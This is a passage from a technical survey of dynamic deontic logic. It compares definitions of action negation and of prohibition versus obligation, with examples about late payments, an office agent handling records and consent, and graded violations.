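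Meyer's system can serve both creditors if the model has two violation constants: "overdue", which becomes false when the debtor pays, and "was late", which stays true once it becomes true. If the debtor waits and then pays, only "was late" is true. But the permanent constant brings back the earlier problem, because every later act by the debtor ends in a state where "was late" is true, and the act therefore counts as forbidden.

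Meyer describes a remedy that he, Dignum and Wieringa proposed in 1994, which compares the state before an action with the state after it:

- If V is false before and true after every way of doing α, α is forbidden as a deterioration.
- If V is true before and false after every way of doing α, α is permitted as an improvement.
- If V keeps its value, whether true or false, α is indifferent.

Buying a newspaper after a late payment is then indifferent, although "was late" is still true. Unfortunately, paying the next debt late is also indifferent. Meyer suggests a separate constant for each norm, but the debtor breaks the same norm twice, so the model needs a constant for each debt. The comparison also doesn't solve the end-state problem by itself. If V is "overdue", V is false both before and after the plan "wait, then pay", so the plan as a whole is indifferent. The creditor sees the deterioration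 only by assessing the two acts separately.

In Ju and van Eijck's logic, a creditor can get both answers from the constant "overdue". The formula ‖wait;pay‖overdue is true, so the plan involved a breach, but ‖wait‖‖pay‖overdue is false, so nothing is outstanding at the end. For a single act, the process modality tests only the state after it, so applying it one act at a time tests the final state. If the creditor doesn't regard late payment as a breach, the model should make V false in Overdue and true only in a later state, such as Default.

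With coloured transitions, a creditor who wants late payment to cancel the delay has to set a second deadline, because a transition's colour cannot depend on what the debtor does next. If waiting past the first of the month is red, no later payment can make the run green again. If it is green, the run of a debtor who never pays stays green until a later transition is red, such as the one for the thirtieth day.

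Csirmaz's levels make this choice unnecessary. The creditor can assign a middle level to waiting past the due date and the lowest level to letting the thirtieth day pass without payment. Paying on time then ranks above paying late, which ranks above not paying. The company can also use levels so that repairing a leak improves a plan's rank. If it assigns the lowest level to finishing a task with a leak still in place, a plan to read, send, unsend and finish ranks above a plan to read, send and finish. Both still rank below a plan with no leak.

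## What counts as not carrying out a plan

In Meyer's system, a duty to do α is a prohibition of not-α, so what the duty requires depends on what counts as not doing α. This seems easy to define for a single act. Suppose the office agent does one thing at a time and has four possible acts: reading (r), sending (s), obtaining consent (c) and saving a draft (x). Not reading then means doing one of the other three.

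It is harder to say what counts as not carrying out the plan r;s, reading and then sending. An agent that has read and then stopped has not sent, but it still could. An agent that reads, sends and saves a draft has done more than the plan, and it would be odd to say it refrained from the plan. An agent that obtains consent and then sends has done the second step without the first.

Five tests help to compare the answers that logicians have given:

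- No course of action should count both as doing α and as not doing α.
- Carrying on after α should not turn it into not doing α, so α;β should not be a way of not doing α.
- Not-not-α should be α again.
- The definition should cover repetition, since the office rule needs the plan r;d*;s, where d is any act but c.
- A program should be able to work out what follows from formulas that contain not-α.

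Ju and van Eijck insist on the first two, and the third is one of Meyer's axioms. The fourth is close to Jan Broersen's requirement that negation should not restrict the use of other action operators.

### The complement of a relation

Ordinary dynamic logic treats an action as a set of pairs of states. The pair (Clear, Exposed) belongs to r because reading can take the agent from Clear to Exposed. The traditional definition of negation, which Sun and Dong, in *Stratified action negation, a logic about travel*, review before offering their own, takes all the pairs that are left over:

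R(not-α) = (W×W) − R(α)

Here W is the set of all states and R(α) is the set of pairs for α. The office diagram has three states, so there are nine possible pairs. If we again assume that no act repairs a leak, r;s ends in Breach wherever it starts, which gives it the pairs (Clear, Breach), (Exposed, Breach) and (Breach, Breach). The other six pairs make up not-(r;s), and two of them, (Breach, Clear) and (Breach, Exposed), lead out of Breach. The agent could therefore undo a leak by not carrying out the plan to read and then send, although no act in the diagram undoes one.

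The same problem looks even stranger in the situation calculus, a logic that AI researchers use to reason about action. Each situation is a history, either the initial situation, S0, or the result of doing an act in an earlier situation. Eating a pizza leads from one history to a slightly longer one. Claßen and Delgrande point out in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus* that the simple complement, not eating a pizza, then connects every other pair of histories. This includes the pair that leads from the present back to S0, so going back in time would count as a way of not eating a pizza.

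The full complement passes the first and third tests by construction and handles repetition, but it fails the second test. Reading leads from Clear only to Exposed, so not-r contains the pair (Clear, Clear). But an agent that reads and then obtains consent also goes from Clear to Clear, so this definition counts that sequence as a way of not reading.

### Only what the agent can reach

In *Relativized Action Negation for Dynamic Logics* (2003) and again in *Action negation and alternative reductions for dynamic deontic logics*, Broersen remedies this by taking the complement relative to something smaller than W×W, namely the largest action that can be built from the basic acts with the logic's operators. If the logic has neither sequence nor repetition, that action is "any one act". With sequence it is "any series of acts", and with repetition the series may also be empty.

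In the office, Breach leads only to Breach, so the two impossible pairs disappear. Not-(r;s) then contains only (Clear, Clear), (Clear, Exposed), (Exposed, Clear) and (Exposed, Exposed). An agent in Breach now cannot avoid doing r;s, because any act leaves the agent where r;s would have left it, so a duty to do r;s would hold there trivially.

The second test still fails, since (Clear, Clear) is reachable and remains in not-r. Claßen and Delgrande run into the same difficulty with histories, which record every act, so the failure can't be blamed only on the diagram, whose three states don't record everything the agent has done. Their relativised version counts s′ as a result of not doing α in s if some series of acts leads from s to s′ and α does not. The history "α, β" differs from the history "α", so doing α and then β is again a way of not doing α. For r;s, this negation contains every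 continuation except exactly "read, send", including reading and stopping, and reading, sending and saving a draft.

Sun and Dong accept Broersen's reasons for dropping the full complement, but they object that in his account "α or not-α" is always the same action, the largest one, whatever α is. In their example, Hamlet has permission to be or not to be, and James Bond has permission to kill or not to kill. If permission is free choice, Bond's permission allows him to kill and Hamlet's doesn't, yet in Broersen's account both permissions concern the same action.

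Their own proposal makes the negation depend on where the agent can do α:

R(not-α) = (pre(α)×W) − R(α)

Here pre(α) is the set of states in which the agent can do α. (If α is impossible in every state, not-α is all of W×W.) Suppose the only states are being in Thailand, being in the UK and being in Vietnam, and α is "stay in Thailand, or go from Thailand to the UK". Then not-α is "go from Thailand to Vietnam".

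This separates Hamlet's permission from Bond's only if the states where being is possible differ from the states where killing is possible. The definition also doesn't depend on whether one can get from Thailand to Vietnam. In the office diagram, every act is available in every state, so pre(r;s) is all of W. The stratified negation is therefore the full complement again, including the two pairs that lead out of Breach.

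### Meyer's axioms

Meyer began with laws that he thought negation must reasonably obey. Claßen and Delgrande, in *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions*, restate the five:

- not-not-α = α
- not-(α;β) = not-α ∪ (α;not-β)
- not-(α∪β) = not-α & not-β
- not-(α&β) = not-α ∪ not-β
- not-(if φ then α else β) = if φ then not-α else not-β

The law for sequences gives an agent two ways to fail at α;β. It can fail to do α, or it can do α and then fail to do β. For the office plan this means:

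not-(r;s) = (s∪c∪x) ∪ (r;(r∪c∪x))

Four acts give sixteen possible sequences of two acts, and this definition counts all of them except r;s (read, then send) as failures to carry out the plan. Reading alone is not yet a failure, because the next act determines whether the agent carries out the plan. The law also makes a duty to do r;s equivalent to two duties together: the agent must read, and it has a duty to send once it has read.

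The axioms are based on a construction with traces, which are infinite sequences of steps. Meyer first identifies an action with the set of all traces that begin with some way of doing it. So r stands for the set of all traces that begin with r, and r;s stands for the smaller set that begin with r and then s. An action in this sense constrains only the beginning of a trace. In Meyer's example, anyone who opens a door and then leaves has opened the door, so doing both "open the door" and "open the door, then leave" amounts to doing the longer action.

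Not-α is then the set of all the other infinite courses. A course that doesn't begin with r;s either begins with another act or begins with r and continues with something other than s, as the law for sequences requires. At this stage the definition passes the first two tests for r;s, because no course both begins with r;s and doesn't, and any course that begins with r;s;x also begins with r;s.

In the last step of the construction, Meyer converts each set of traces into a set of pairs of states, because he needs states to evaluate [α]φ. Ju and van Eijck argue that this conversion loses the information that distinguished α from not-α, though they credit Meyer with seeing the requirement and designing the traces to meet it.

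The office example shows this loss. An agent in Exposed that sends immediately does not start by reading, so it has not done r;s. But it goes from Exposed to Breach, as does an agent that reads again and then sends. The pair (Exposed, Breach) therefore belongs to both r;s and not-(r;s). The second test fails in the same way. From Clear, reading and then obtaining consent has the same pair as saving a draft, which is a way of not reading.

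This charge is correct but barely affects Meyer's definitions. F(α) depends on the states after α, and O(α) on the states after not-α. Neither depends on whether some pair of states belongs to both α and not-α. If sending at once and reading before sending both lead to a leak, V should be true after either. The overlap does matter to an auditor who has only snapshots of the office from before and after the agent acted. If they show Exposed and then Breach, the auditor can't tell whether the agent carried out r;s.

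A second kind of overlap has nothing to do with pairs of states. Claßen and Delgrande give a semantics in which all five of Meyer's axioms hold and which works with whole traces. They then show that a trace can still belong to both a plan and its negation. Their counterexample has the form (a∪(a;b));c. In the office it could be the plan "read, with or without obtaining consent afterwards, and then send":

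(r∪(r;c));s

An agent that does r, c and s carries out this plan, because r followed by c is one way of doing the first part, and s is the second part. But r alone is also a way of doing the first part, and the agent followed it with c instead of s. By the law for sequences, the agent has therefore also failed to carry out the plan. This can happen whenever one way of doing the first part is the beginning of another.

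Claßen and Delgrande answer that Meyer's original system already allows the overlap, and that it doesn't conflict with any of the results about obligation, permission and prohibition. They add that an appendix to Meyer's 1988 paper defines a semantics without the overlap, but that this semantics is more complicated than theirs and uses sets of traces instead of single traces.

In the simpler semantics, the negation of a plan also depends on how the plan is written. The plan (r;s)∪(r;c;s) covers the same courses as (r∪(r;c));s. An agent fails at the first form only if it fails at both branches, and an agent that does r, c and s does not fail at the second branch. So doing r, c and s counts as failing to carry out the plan under the second form only. A company that used this negation would need its staff to write plans in a standard form. Otherwise, two clerks could encode the same duty differently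 without noticing.

According to Ju and van Eijck, the difficulty of adding repetition to Meyer's account was one of Broersen's reasons for looking elsewhere. Claßen and Delgrande do add it, and in their semantics not-(α*) turns out to be an action that nobody can perform. This is reasonable, because α* includes doing α no times at all, and no agent can fail at that. Together with the law for sequences, it gives the following negation for the plan behind the office rule:

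not-(r;d*;s) = not-r ∪ (r;d*;not-s)

The right-hand side contains r;x, because d can occur zero times and x is not s. An agent that reads, saves a draft and sends therefore counts, under the same definition, as both carrying out the forbidden plan and not carrying it out. This doesn't affect F(r;d*;s), which contains no negation. But if a company defined compliance as doing not-(r;d*;s), a plain leak would count as compliant.

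### Refraining from every part

Heinrich Wansing's account is stricter about what refraining takes. To refrain from a sequence is to refrain from each of its parts:

not-(α;β) = not-α;not-β

Of the sixteen courses of two acts, nine satisfy this for r;s because their first act is not r and their second is not s. One course is r;s itself. The other six are neither ways of doing r;s nor ways of refraining from it. In three of them the agent reads first but doesn't then send, and in the other three it sends second without having read first.

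The gap changes what a duty requires, because O(r;s) now forbids only (not-r;not-s). An agent with a duty to read and then send could obtain consent instead of reading, then send, without breaching that duty. Claßen and Delgrande call Wansing's proposal technically pleasing but cite Broersen's objection that it assumes too much for many contexts. It does suit some contexts. For example, a clerk who must keep out of a sale because of a conflict of interest should neither draft the contract nor sign it, and doing only one of the two would not count as keeping out.

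Sun and Dong report two further conditions of Wansing's. The negation of a repeated action is the repetition of its negation, or not-(α*) = (not-α)*, and the negation of a test φ? is the test of "not φ". They also report a second objection from Broersen, that the conditions are too liberal. In a language without tests, defining not-α as α itself would still satisfy the conditions for sequence and repetition.

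A defender can answer this by first defining negation for single acts, so that not-r is s∪c∪x, and then using the conditions only to extend it to longer plans. Double negation then works for sequences and repetitions. But a repetition can still overlap with its negation. Both x* and (not-x)* include doing nothing, so an agent that does nothing counts as both repeating the act of saving a draft and refraining from repeating it. Ju and van Eijck find similar overlaps in a later manuscript by Sun and Dong, which applies Wansing's rules on top of a stratified negation for single acts. In that system, not-α can overlap with α and with α;β.

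### Doing something else

Ju and van Eijck start from the idea that refraining from an action means doing something else, and they impose two principles on "something else". The first is symmetry, meaning that if doing α is doing something else than β, then doing β is doing something else than α. The second, which they call the principle of perfect tense, is that an agent that has done an action will always have done it.

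The two principles settle the hard cases for r;s (reading and then sending). Reading is something other than sending, so by the perfect tense, an agent that has read and then sent has still done something other than start by sending. By symmetry, an agent that starts by sending has done something other than r;s. Reading alone does not count as something other than r;s. Every agent that has done r;s has also read, so if reading did count, every agent that did r;s would also have done something other than r;s.

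The formal definition compares sequences of acts. Two sequences are *x-different* if neither is an initial segment of the other. The *opposite* of α is the set of all sequences that are x-different from every way of doing α. For the office plan, with U for any act, the opposite is:

((s∪c∪x);U*) ∪ (r;(r∪c∪x);U*)

The opposite of r;s does not include reading alone, because that is the beginning of r;s. It also does not include reading, sending and saving a draft, because that extends r;s. It does include c;r;s, even though that course contains a reading followed by a message, because the definition compares courses from their first act onward.

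The opposite of α contains no way of doing α or α;β, since every way of doing α;β begins with a way of doing α. Ju and van Eijck extend this from sequences of acts to traces of states by assuming that no two basic acts share a transition. The office diagram violates this assumption because c, s and x all lead from Clear to Clear. To satisfy it, a developer would have to split the states so that each records the last act.

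Ju and van Eijck also offer a second logic, which drops the assumption and compares traces of states directly. Starting in Exposed, reading and then sending has the trace Exposed, Exposed, Breach. Saving a draft and then sending has the same trace, so in the second logic it doesn't count as doing something other than r;s. Which version is right depends on whether the company identifies acts by name or by effect.

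Repetition causes no difficulty. Ju and van Eijck prove that if there are finitely many basic acts, then the opposite of any plan built from sequence, choice and repetition is itself a plan of that kind. The construction has four steps:

1. Take all the ways of doing α.
2. Add every sequence that extends one of them.
3. Add every initial segment of the sequences collected so far.
4. Take all the sequences that are left.

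Each step turns a regular set of sequences, one that a finite automaton can recognise, into another regular set. Applied to the plan behind the office rule, r;d*;s, the construction gives:

((s∪c∪x);U*) ∪ (r;(r∪x)*;c;U*)

The agent does something other than the forbidden plan if its first act is not reading, or if it reads and then obtains consent before sending anything. Reading, saving a draft and then sending no longer counts as both carrying out the plan and doing something else. Reading and then saving drafts forever counts as neither, because the agent could still send at any time.

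Part of Meyer's law for sequences still holds. As long as there is some way of doing β, every course in the opposite of α;β is either in the opposite of α or consists of α followed by the opposite of β. The converse can fail. In Ju and van Eijck's counterexample, the agent can do the first part as either a or a;a, so one way of doing it is the beginning of the other, as in the plan on which Claßen and Delgrande's traces overlap. For such plans, one can either keep the whole law and accept that α and not-α overlap, or keep them apart and give up the converse.

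Double negation also fails in one direction. The opposite of the opposite of α includes every way of doing α, but it may include other courses of action too. For example, the double opposite of r;s includes everything that begins with r;s, such as r;s;x. The double opposite of "read, then do any one of the four acts" is "read, then do anything or nothing", which also includes reading and stopping.

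Ju and van Eijck suggest that the failure to get α back by taking its opposite twice disappears for what they call normatively concise actions. For example, a duty to read and then do any act at all amounts to a duty to read, so only "read" is concise. They leave the exact definition for later work. Even for concise actions, the double opposite could match α only if we ignore what the agent does afterwards, because the double opposite of the single act r also contains r;x. The failure matters when someone rewrites a prohibition as a duty and then back into a prohibition.

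### Negating one act at a time

In their 2020 work on the situation calculus, Claßen and Delgrande avoid most of these problems by applying negation only to actions that take exactly one step. Not-α is then any single act that is not a way of doing α. Actions built from single steps by choice, joint performance and this negation form a Boolean algebra, so they obey the laws for "or", "and" and "not". In particular, α and not-α have no act in common, together they cover every act, and not-not-α is α.

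The definition would give absurd results for longer plans. The plan r;s takes two acts, so no single act is a way of doing it. Every single act would therefore count as not doing it, even reading, which is the first half of the plan.

Sequences can still contain negated steps, which is enough to state some rules about plans. Claßen and Delgrande have a form of rule for what the agent ought to do immediately after an act. The rule "after reading, do not send" becomes:

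(not-r;U) ∪ (U;not-s)

These are the same fifteen two-act courses that Meyer's law picks out, but the expression only covers courses of a fixed length. If the agent saves a draft between the two acts, the company needs another expression with three steps, and a longer one for each further draft. Claßen and Delgrande leave repetition out of their language here, so no single expression covers every possible number of drafts.

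### Deciding what follows

A logic is decidable if a program can determine, for every formula, whether it is true in some model. Checking a formula in one given diagram is a different task. If the diagram is finite, a program can list all the pairs for r;s and take their complement, or build an automaton for the opposite. Decidability matters when a company wants to know whether two sets of rules can be satisfied together before anyone has drawn a diagram.

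PDL is decidable without negated actions but undecidable with the full complement of every action. Complement and choice together can define what two actions have in common, so for two actions h and v, a formula can require that nothing belong to both h;v and not-(v;h). This means that any state the agent can reach by h and then v can also be reached by v and then h. If this holds everywhere and both actions are always possible, the model contains grids of every size, with h as a step to the right and v as a step up. Further formulas can require each state to carry one of a given set of tiles and neighbouring tiles to match. A program that decided all such formulas could tell, for any set of tiles, whether it can cover an infinite grid, and mathematicians have proved that no program can do this.

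Limiting the complement to what the agent can reach doesn't help if negation still applies to sequences, because the agent can reach every point of the grid.

If negation applies only to single acts, the resulting logic is decidable in exponential time, as PDL itself is. Carsten Lutz and Dirk Walther proved this in *PDL with Negation of Atomic Programs* (2005). In their logic, the negation of a single act is still the complement over all pairs of states, so it still includes impossible transitions. Their theorem also covers Wansing's account for plans built from sequence and repetition, because his conditions move every negation inward until it applies to a single act.

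For the remaining accounts, the problem reduces to ordinary PDL. Meyer's axioms also move negation inward, and when the list of acts is finite, "not this step" is a choice among the other steps. The same holds for Claßen and Delgrande's single-step negation. However, their full language can also quantify over objects, and no program can decide every formula of that kind.

One can translate Ju and van Eijck's logic of acts by replacing every basic act a in a plan with a;(not-V)?, which lets the agent continue only if there is no violation after a. The original plan is permitted exactly when the agent can complete the modified one. Their assumption that no two acts share a transition doesn't limit the translation, because one can unfold any PDL model into a tree where the assumption is true. The opposite of a plan is also a plan, so the translation covers obligations too, but the opposite may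 be much longer than the original.

| Account of not-α | Are α and not-α disjoint? | Can α;β count as not doing α? | Does not-not-α return α? | Does repetition fit in? | Is reasoning decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complement over all pairs of states | yes | yes | yes | yes | no; yes with negation of single acts only |
| Complement over reachable pairs | yes | yes | yes | yes | no, if negation applies to sequences |
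| Meyer's axioms with his relational semantics | not always | yes | yes | not in Meyer's own language | yes, without repetition |
| Refraining from every part | not always | yes, in some cases | yes, if it does for single acts | yes | yes, for sequence and repetition |
| Opposite: doing something else | yes | no | no, it may return more | yes | yes |
| Negation of single steps only | yes | no | yes | no | yes, with finitely many acts and no quantifiers |

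## Prohibiting a plan versus requiring its complement

A company that wants to rule out r;s, reading a record and then sending, can write the rule as a prohibition, F(r;s), or as a duty to do the complement, O(not-(r;s)). In Meyer's system the two formulas are equivalent. O(β) is short for F(not-β), and putting not-α in the place of β gives:

O(not-α) = F(not-not-α) = F(α)

The last step uses his axiom that not-not-α is α. For r;s, his other laws for negation lead to the same result:

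- not-(r;s) = not-r ∪ (r;not-s)
- not-not-(r;s) = r & not-(r;not-s) = r & (not-r ∪ (r;s))

The agent can't both read and not read in the same step, so only r & (r;s) is left. Doing r together with r;s is the same as doing r;s.

The two rules can differ only if not-not-α is not the same as α, or if the logic doesn't define O through F as in the equation.

### When double negation fails

In Ju and van Eijck's logic, not carrying out a plan α means doing something else. A duty to do something else implies that α is prohibited, written F(α), because every way of doing α belongs to the opposite of its opposite. But α can be prohibited without a duty to do something else. They don't spell this out, but it follows from their definitions and one of their examples.

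Suppose there are only two acts, a and b, and the plan is a;(a∪b). With U* for any series of acts, including none:

- The ways of doing the plan are a;a and a;b.
- The opposite of the plan is b;U*, which covers every course that begins with b.
- The opposite of b;U* is a;U*, which covers every course that begins with a, including a by itself.

Suppose a is harmless but any second act after it leads to a bad state. Every trace of a;a and a;b then passes through a bad state, so F(a;(a∪b)) is true. The duty to do something else is true only if every trace of a;U* passes through a bad state. The trace of a by itself doesn't, so the duty is false.

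For instance, let a be reading and b sending, and suppose a company allows the agent one reading per task and nothing after it. An agent that reads once and stops has obeyed the prohibition, but it has not carried out the plan's complement, because the only way to do that was to begin by sending.

The two formulas agree for the single sequence a;b. The opposite of a;b is (b;U*) ∪ (a;a;U*), and the opposite of that is a;b;U*. Every trace of a;b;U* begins with a trace of a;b, so if a;b always passes through a bad state, a;b;U* does too.

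After doing a, an agent following a;b can still do something else by doing a again, but an agent following a;(a∪b) can only complete the plan or stop. In general, the double opposite of a plan contains exactly the courses of action after which no continuation counts as doing something else. If α is forbidden, the duty to do something else fails when the agent can reach such a point without breaking any rule.

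Adding a third act c closes the gap for a;(a∪b), because a;c then counts as doing something else. This holds even if the agent can never do c, because this version of the logic compares acts by name. Ju and van Eijck remark that in reality we never stop acting, because even doing nothing is doing something. A developer who agrees can get the same effect by adding "wait" to the list of acts.

Waiting doesn't help with a more ordinary rule. Suppose the office agent can't obtain consent and can only read, send and save a draft (x). The company forbids it from ever sending after reading, F(r;U*;s). The agent may still read and then save drafts indefinitely. But a duty to do something other than r;U*;s would be a duty not to begin by reading, because an agent that has read could always send later. A company that rewrote its prohibition as this duty would forbid reading altogether.

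The original office rule, F(r;d*;s), where d is any act except consent, doesn't have this problem. Consent gives the agent something else it can do after reading, so the prohibition and the duty agree.

Ju and van Eijck's second logic compares traces of states, so what the agent can do matters. In this logic, the gap can appear even for a;b if b is the only act available after a. It also appears for the office rule if the agent can't obtain consent in Exposed, for example because nobody can reach the customer.

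### What carrying out the complement involves

The other accounts of negation mostly keep the double-negation law, so under them F(r;s) and O(not-(r;s)) forbid the same thing. They still differ on which courses of action carry out not-(r;s). The table below compares Meyer's laws, Wansing's rule that refraining from a sequence means refraining from each part, and Broersen's complement relative to what the agent can reach. The entries for Broersen assume that each history of acts leads to a different state.

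| Course of action | Meyer | Wansing | Broersen |
|---|---|---|---|
| save a draft, obtain consent | yes | yes | yes |
| obtain consent, send | yes | no | yes |
| read, save a draft | yes | no | yes |
| read, then stop | not yet | no | yes |
| read, send, save a draft | no | no | yes |
| read, send | no | no | no |

A planner needs this table when it searches for a course of action that fulfils O(not-(r;s)). With Wansing's rule, it would never begin by reading, although reading and then saving a draft breaks no rule. With Broersen's complement, it could propose to read the record, send it and then save a draft, which leaks the record but still counts as "not reading and sending". A monitor that looks for violations doesn't need the table, because a violation is a way of doing not-not-(r;s), which is r;s in all three accounts (in Wansing's, as long as double negation holds for single acts).

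Positive duties fare worse under Broersen's definition. In Exposed, the company might forbid every act except obtaining consent, F(r∪s∪x), or require consent, O(c). In Meyer's system these rules are equivalent if the agent does one thing at a time, because not-c is r∪s∪x. In a language with sequences, Broersen's not-c also contains c;x, obtaining consent and then saving a draft. O(c) is then true only if c;x ends in a violation, so an agent that obtains consent breaks its duty to do so if it does anything else afterwards.

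The result is even stranger if the language includes repetition, because the largest action then includes the empty series, and doing nothing counts as a way of not doing c. O(c) can then be true only in a state where V already holds, so the agent acquires the duty only after something has gone wrong. Neither problem arises if negation applies to single acts and yields single acts.

### How duties and prohibitions divide

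A duty to carry out a sequence applies at once, but a prohibition on a sequence restricts nothing until its first part is done. In Meyer's system:

- O(α;β) = O(α) and [α]O(β)
- F(α;β) = [α]F(β)

The first theorem implies that an agent with a duty to read, obtain consent and then send must read now, obtain consent once it has read, and send once it has consent. A later section covers the temporal logics needed to express deadlines for such a duty.

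Ju and van Eijck's logic gives almost the same result if the first part of the plan is a single act a. Their definitions yield O(a;β) = O(a) and [a](V or O(β)). The difference is that if a leads to a bad state, the agent does not necessarily have a duty to do β afterwards.

For conditional plans, duties and prohibitions behave alike. O(if φ then α else β) is true when the branch that applies is obligatory. For choice and joint performance, they are mirror images:

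- O(α&β) = O(α) and O(β), while F(α∪β) = F(α) and F(β).
- O(α) implies O(α∪β), while F(α) implies F(α&β).

Rewriting a prohibition on r;s as a duty gives O(not-(r;s)). Since not-(r;s) is the choice not-r ∪ (r;not-s), this is a duty either not to read, or to read and then not send. In Clear, the agent has this duty but no duty to do either one in particular. O(not-r) is false there because reading is allowed, and O(r;not-s) is false because nothing requires the agent to read.

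Ross's paradox also involves duties to do one of several alternatives. By the theorem that O(α) implies O(α∪β), someone who ought to mail a letter ought to mail it or burn it. The theorem holds because anyone who does neither α nor β doesn't do α, so if not doing α is always a violation, doing neither is too. Ju and van Eijck's logic has the same theorem, and they don't regard it as a problem.

There is a good case for their view. The duty to mail the letter remains in force alongside the weaker duty, so burning the letter is still a violation. The theorem also looks harmless when we state it for prohibitions: if reading is forbidden, so is reading while saving a draft. The danger arises when software treats each duty separately. If the company required consent right after every reading, O(c) would hold in Exposed, and O(c∪s) would follow. A planner that received only O(c∪s) might choose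 to send.

Ross's theorem does more damage in combination with Meyer's law for negated sequences. Suppose that reading is forbidden. Then:

1. F(r) is the same as O(not-r).
2. By Ross's theorem, O(not-r) implies O(not-r ∪ (r;not-s)).
3. The action in brackets is not-(r;s), so the agent has a duty to do not-(r;s).
4. That duty is F(r;s), which equals [r]F(s).

So if reading is forbidden, sending is forbidden after reading. The same steps work for any α and β, so once an agent has done something forbidden, everything it could do next is also forbidden, including repairing the damage. Anglberger, in *Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics*, reports that he proved this theorem for Meyer's system in 2008. If O(α) also implies P(α), the theorem entails that no possible action is forbidden.

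Meyer's condition on the length of actions blocks the second step of the derivation, because not-r takes one step and r;not-s takes two. This fits his report that the theorem belongs to a simplified version of his logic. But Anglberger points out that van der Meyden's example of the killer who surrenders needs only the definition F(α) = [α]V and basic dynamic logic, not the laws for negation. Anglberger therefore concludes that this definition must be abandoned.

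### Impossible acts and forbidden alternatives

A plan with no executions counts as forbidden, so a test that F(r;s) holds would pass on an agent whose reading tool is broken, and the prohibition could be false once someone repairs the tool. Requiring the complement doesn't help, because wherever double negation holds, the duty is true for the same reason. A tester can avoid the mistake by also checking ⟨r;s⟩true, which is true when the agent can carry out the plan.

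Duties can also hold vacuously. In a state where no act can be performed, Ju and van Eijck's logic makes every single act both forbidden and obligatory, so "ought" doesn't imply "can". In Sun and Dong's stratified account, if α is impossible in one state but possible in another, not-α has no executions in the state where α is impossible. Combined with Meyer's definition of duty, this would give an agent without access to the mail server both a duty to send and a prohibition on sending.

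In Ju and van Eijck's awkward states, the agent has options but all of them are forbidden, so it has a duty to do something it may not do. Rewriting the prohibitions F(α) and F(not-α) as duties doesn't resolve the conflict, because they become O(not-α) and O(α).

Anglberger's example is a pilot whose plane is about to crash because of a technical failure. She can crash-land it, which may save some of the passengers, or do nothing, which will kill them all. Both options lead to a violation, so Meyer's definition forbids both. Most people would say that only doing nothing is forbidden.

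Meyer himself had introduced several violation constants in 1987, V₁ to Vₙ, for violations of different degrees. He defined a prohibition of degree i as [α]Vᵢ. Anglberger objects that this merely repeats the old definition at each degree, along with its unwanted theorems. He adds an axiom that a violation of one degree is also a violation of every lower degree, as a sentence of ten days in prison includes nine days. He then calls α forbidden if three conditions hold:

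- α may lead to a violation.
- The agent is able to refrain from α.
- For some degree k, every way of doing α leads to Vₖ, but some way of refraining doesn't.

The third condition already implies the second. The first condition excludes impossible acts, so F(α) can no longer be true for lack of a counterexample. Thus α is forbidden if the agent can do it and the mildest possible result of refraining is milder than the mildest possible result of α. α and not-α can't both be forbidden, because the mildest result of each would have to be milder than that of the other. Under this definition, the pilot is allowed to crash-land and forbidden to do nothing.

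Anglberger leaves open whether his definition creates new paradoxes. An obvious weakness is that it compares best cases without considering how likely they are. For example, if crash-landing were certain to kill one passenger and doing nothing had a one-in-a-million chance of killing nobody, the definition would forbid the crash-landing.

The miners' puzzle, an example in Cignarale's *From Actions to Obligations* (2026), has the same structure. Ten miners are together in one of two shafts, and the rescuers don't know which. Floodwater is coming, and the rescuers can block only one shaft. If they block the right one, everyone survives; if they block the wrong one, all ten die; and if they block neither, one dies. If the degree of violation is the number of deaths, Anglberger's definition forbids leaving both shafts open, because blocking one might save everyone.

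In Cignarale's logic, an agent ought to do the act with the highest expected value among its alternatives. If we measure value by the number of survivors and treat the two locations as equally likely, blocking either shaft has an expected value of (10+0)/2 = 5 and blocking neither has 9. So the rescuers ought to leave both shafts open, which is the answer most people give.

This logic has neither a violation constant nor action negation, so it contains no formula like O(not-α). The rule-writer lists the alternatives and assigns values to outcomes. A finite list always has an alternative with the highest value, so the ranking never rejects them all. But to rule out leaks completely, a company has to give a leak such a low value that no plan with any risk of one ranks highest.

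### Separate definitions for each norm

Other logics deliberately keep F and O separate. In 1980, eight years before Meyer's system, Segerberg defined an action as permitted if every way of doing it leads to a satisfactory state. According to Anglberger, Broersen's *Action negation and alternative reductions for dynamic deontic logics* adopts essentially the same definition, with a special constant for violations of permission, and defines permission, prohibition and obligation separately.

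If prohibition has the constant V_F and duty the constant V_O, then F(α) is [α]V_F and O(not-α) is [not-not-α]V_O. The two can differ even when not-not-α is exactly α, because nothing connects the constants unless the rule-writer adds an axiom. Auditors can therefore use the log to distinguish doing something forbidden from failing to do something required, but a company that wants both kinds of rule has to state both.

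One can also mark the act as bad instead of the state. *A temporal dynamic deontic logic* (2018) uses a constant meaning that a bad thing will be done in the next moment, and it treats refraining from an act as doing something else.

A logic by Fengkui Ju and Karl Nygren, published in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, 2023), does without violation constants. It starts from the norms themselves. For each course of events so far, a model specifies which continuations are legal and which are illegal. In one of their examples, from Bales and Benn, Kwame may give either daughter any amount of pocket money from nothing to £10, but giving one daughter £1 and then the other £10 is wrong. The logic can mark this pair of payments as illegal without having to identify a bad payment or a bad state.

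Ju and Nygren call an action forbidden if at least one way of doing it is illegal, and permitted if every way is legal. F(α∪β) therefore holds exactly when F(α) or F(β) holds, as with the strict prohibition F′. An action that the agent can't perform is automatically permitted and never forbidden. The rule-writer decides whether a continuation can be both legal and illegal, or neither. The rule-writer also decides whether to adopt the principle that if α is forbidden, α followed by anything else is forbidden too. Ju and Nygren call this principle "excluded Robin Hood" because it forbids robbing the rich to give to the poor. Adopting it doesn't make β forbidden after α, so the theorem that Anglberger criticises doesn't follow.

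They leave obligation to future work, and Meyer's definition of it can't simply be added to their account of prohibition. Suppose the office agent is in Exposed, where sending is illegal and the other three acts are legal. Sending is one way of not reading, so not reading would be forbidden and, by Meyer's definition, the agent would have a duty to read. By the same reasoning, it would also have duties to obtain consent and to save a draft, although it can do only one of the three.

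For a duty to do α to be workable, every way of not doing α must be illegal. If double negation holds, O(not-α) then means that every way of doing α is illegal, while F(α) still means that some way is. The two rules now differ on plans with both legal and illegal branches. In Clear, the plan "read or obtain consent, then send" is forbidden because one branch is illegal, but the agent has no duty to do the complement because the other branch is legal.

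## Is the first step of a forbidden plan forbidden?

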